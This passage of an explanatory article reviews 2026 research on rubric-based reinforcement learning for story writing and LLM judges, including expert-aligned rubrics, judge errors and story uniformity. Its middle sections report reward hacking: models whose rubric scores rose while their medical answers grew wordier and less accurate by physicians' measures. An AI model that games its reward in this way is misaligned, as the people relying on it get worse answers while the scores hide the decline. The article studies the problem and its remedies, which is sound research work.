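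Disagreement between readers pushes win rates towards 50%, and the prompts differed, so this comparison can't show how much POLARIS had learned to write what its judge scores highly. But the gap is in the direction we would expect if it had. POLARIS's score on the training rubric also rose from 18.5 to 52.1 when judged by GPT-5.4, which supplied none of the rewards, so the improvement wasn't just a fit to Gemini's scoring.

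The readers' comments suggest that the penalty for overwrought language only partly worked. Readers praised the model's voice and its commitment to the prompt but found the prose heavy, full of jargon and sometimes incoherent. One story opens with air that smells of "ozone, stale ramen broth, and overheated capacitors". The rubric gives up to 20 points for concrete, sensory scenes, the same as for arc, pacing and ending combined, so the model may have replaced purple prose with too much specific detail. A ghost story got 83 out of 100 from a model judge on another benchmark. One reader gave it 1 out of 5 and wrote, "Not scary. Not a ghost story", while the other gave it 4.

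### Teaching a rubric to prefer experts

If the judge prefers the wrong text, training will make the writing worse. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that Meta's researchers tested judges' preferences using scientific papers. They removed a section, such as the introduction, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Judges compared the replacement with the expert's original in both orders and preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. When GPT-5.6 wrote a standard rubric for each task, the AI version scored higher every time.

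According to Meta, these rubrics rewarded the model for covering more and penalized experts for things they had left out on purpose. A rubric can penalize a story in the same way. If Ada never says why she kept Joe's coat on the hook, a rubric that rewards clear motivation might count her silence as an omission.

Meta's *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a remedy called expert-aligned rubrics. The researchers collect expert passages, have a model write a competing version of each, and revise how they generate rubrics so that the experts' passages score higher. In an early check on 52 paper sections, seven rounds of revision turned the model's average lead of 4.2 points on papers held back for testing into a 2.76-point lead for the experts. The researchers then train a writing model on the new rubrics, look for rubrics that still distinguish its work from the experts', and repeat until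 they find no gap.

This reverses the judge's preference, but it assumes that expert stories differ from model stories only in quality. If all the expert stories came from older books, a rubric could reward old-fashioned dialogue. If the method finds no gap, the writer may have caught up, or the method may no longer be able to find the remaining differences.

The 63.5% to 84.6% result concerns scientific papers, but Meta also tried the training on stories. A Qwen model's score on a learned story rubric rose from 2.8 to 8.2, on a scale where human writing scores 10. The best of the other models scored 6.8. Only 38 human judgments support the claim that training improved the writing. In 18 of them, the researchers compared versions of sections from their own papers and preferred the trained model's 16 times. In the other 20, blind readers compared stories and preferred the trained model's 19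 times.

A 19-to-1 result is very unlikely to be luck. But readers were comparing the trained model with the same model before training, which had scored only 2.8, so their choices don't show that the trained model writes as well as a human author or even a leading model. The same method raised the score on Wikipedia articles only from 2.7 to 4.0. Meta acknowledges that the rubrics may still favour its own model.

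### Rising rewards and worse answers

The clearest evidence that training can raise a rubric score while lowering quality comes from outside fiction, mostly from medical questions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied models that gain reward without doing the task better in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, in their study, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%.

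About 90% of that rubric's weight went to including particular things. The model learned to include more of them, and its answers became more complete but wordier and less accurate. A fiction rubric with points for a sensory detail, a subplot and a change in the main character could have the same effect, producing a story that includes all three without developing any of them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the scores. A small Qwen model's score on the kind of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Much of that fall came in the first 50 of 300 training steps. Under the training rubric, a reminder to drink enough water could add as much to the score as the right decision about urgent care, and was far easier to write.

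The researchers then grouped related criteria so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it. This raised the physicians' score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's. Shortening the answers by 42% made almost no difference, so length wasn't the main cause.

Models trained on writing tasks did not show this collapse, though the study does not establish why. Two language-model judges without a rubric preferred the trained model in about 99% and 100% of comparisons. Its score on EQ-Bench's creative writing test rose from 27.9 to 35.0, or to 37.7 with grouped criteria. These results are encouraging, but no person judged the writing. If the judges all favor ornate prose, they could all rate a story as improved when expert readers would think it had got worse.

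A judge can also give credit for something that isn't there. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 medical answers that had met a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete the required content. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. Deleting the required content therefore made them less likely to give credit, but they still gave it in most cases.

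The same error would matter for earned emotion. If a judge still called Ada's reunion earned after Joe's absence had been cut from the story, a model trained on its scores would get little reward for writing the earlier scenes.

One partial defence is to vary the rubric during training. *RubricArmor* describes a method called Rubric Dropout, which leaves out some criteria at random at each training step, so the model can't rely on the same easy points every time. But if imagery raises the scores on most of the criteria, it will also raise the scores on most random selections of them.

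### Do the stories become more alike?

A judge that grades each story separately cannot detect that a model has already used the same ending a hundred times. If that ending keeps scoring slightly above average, training will keep making it more likely. Suppose a model is equally likely to end Ada's story with the coat or with an argument, and each update raises the odds of the coat by 10%. After 50 updates, the odds are about 117 to 1 in favor of the coat, even though readers might have liked both endings almost equally.

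*Narrative Flattening* found that post-training already makes the rhythm of AI stories more uniform, but it didn't isolate the effect of training on a rubric. The main results for Rubicon, Writer-R1, POLARIS and Meta's model don't include a measure of how varied the stories remained. They also don't compare judges' scores with readers' preferences at successive stages of training, so we don't know whether or when the two begin to diverge in fiction.

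A developer could test this by saving a copy of the model every 20 steps and having each copy write several stories for the same prompts. Readers would compare stories from different stages without knowing which came later, while the judge scored them as usual. If the judge's scores kept rising after readers had stopped preferring the newer stories, the developer should stop training there or change the rubric. The same stories would also show whether the model had started repeating a gesture, such as Ada handing Joe his coat, in every story.
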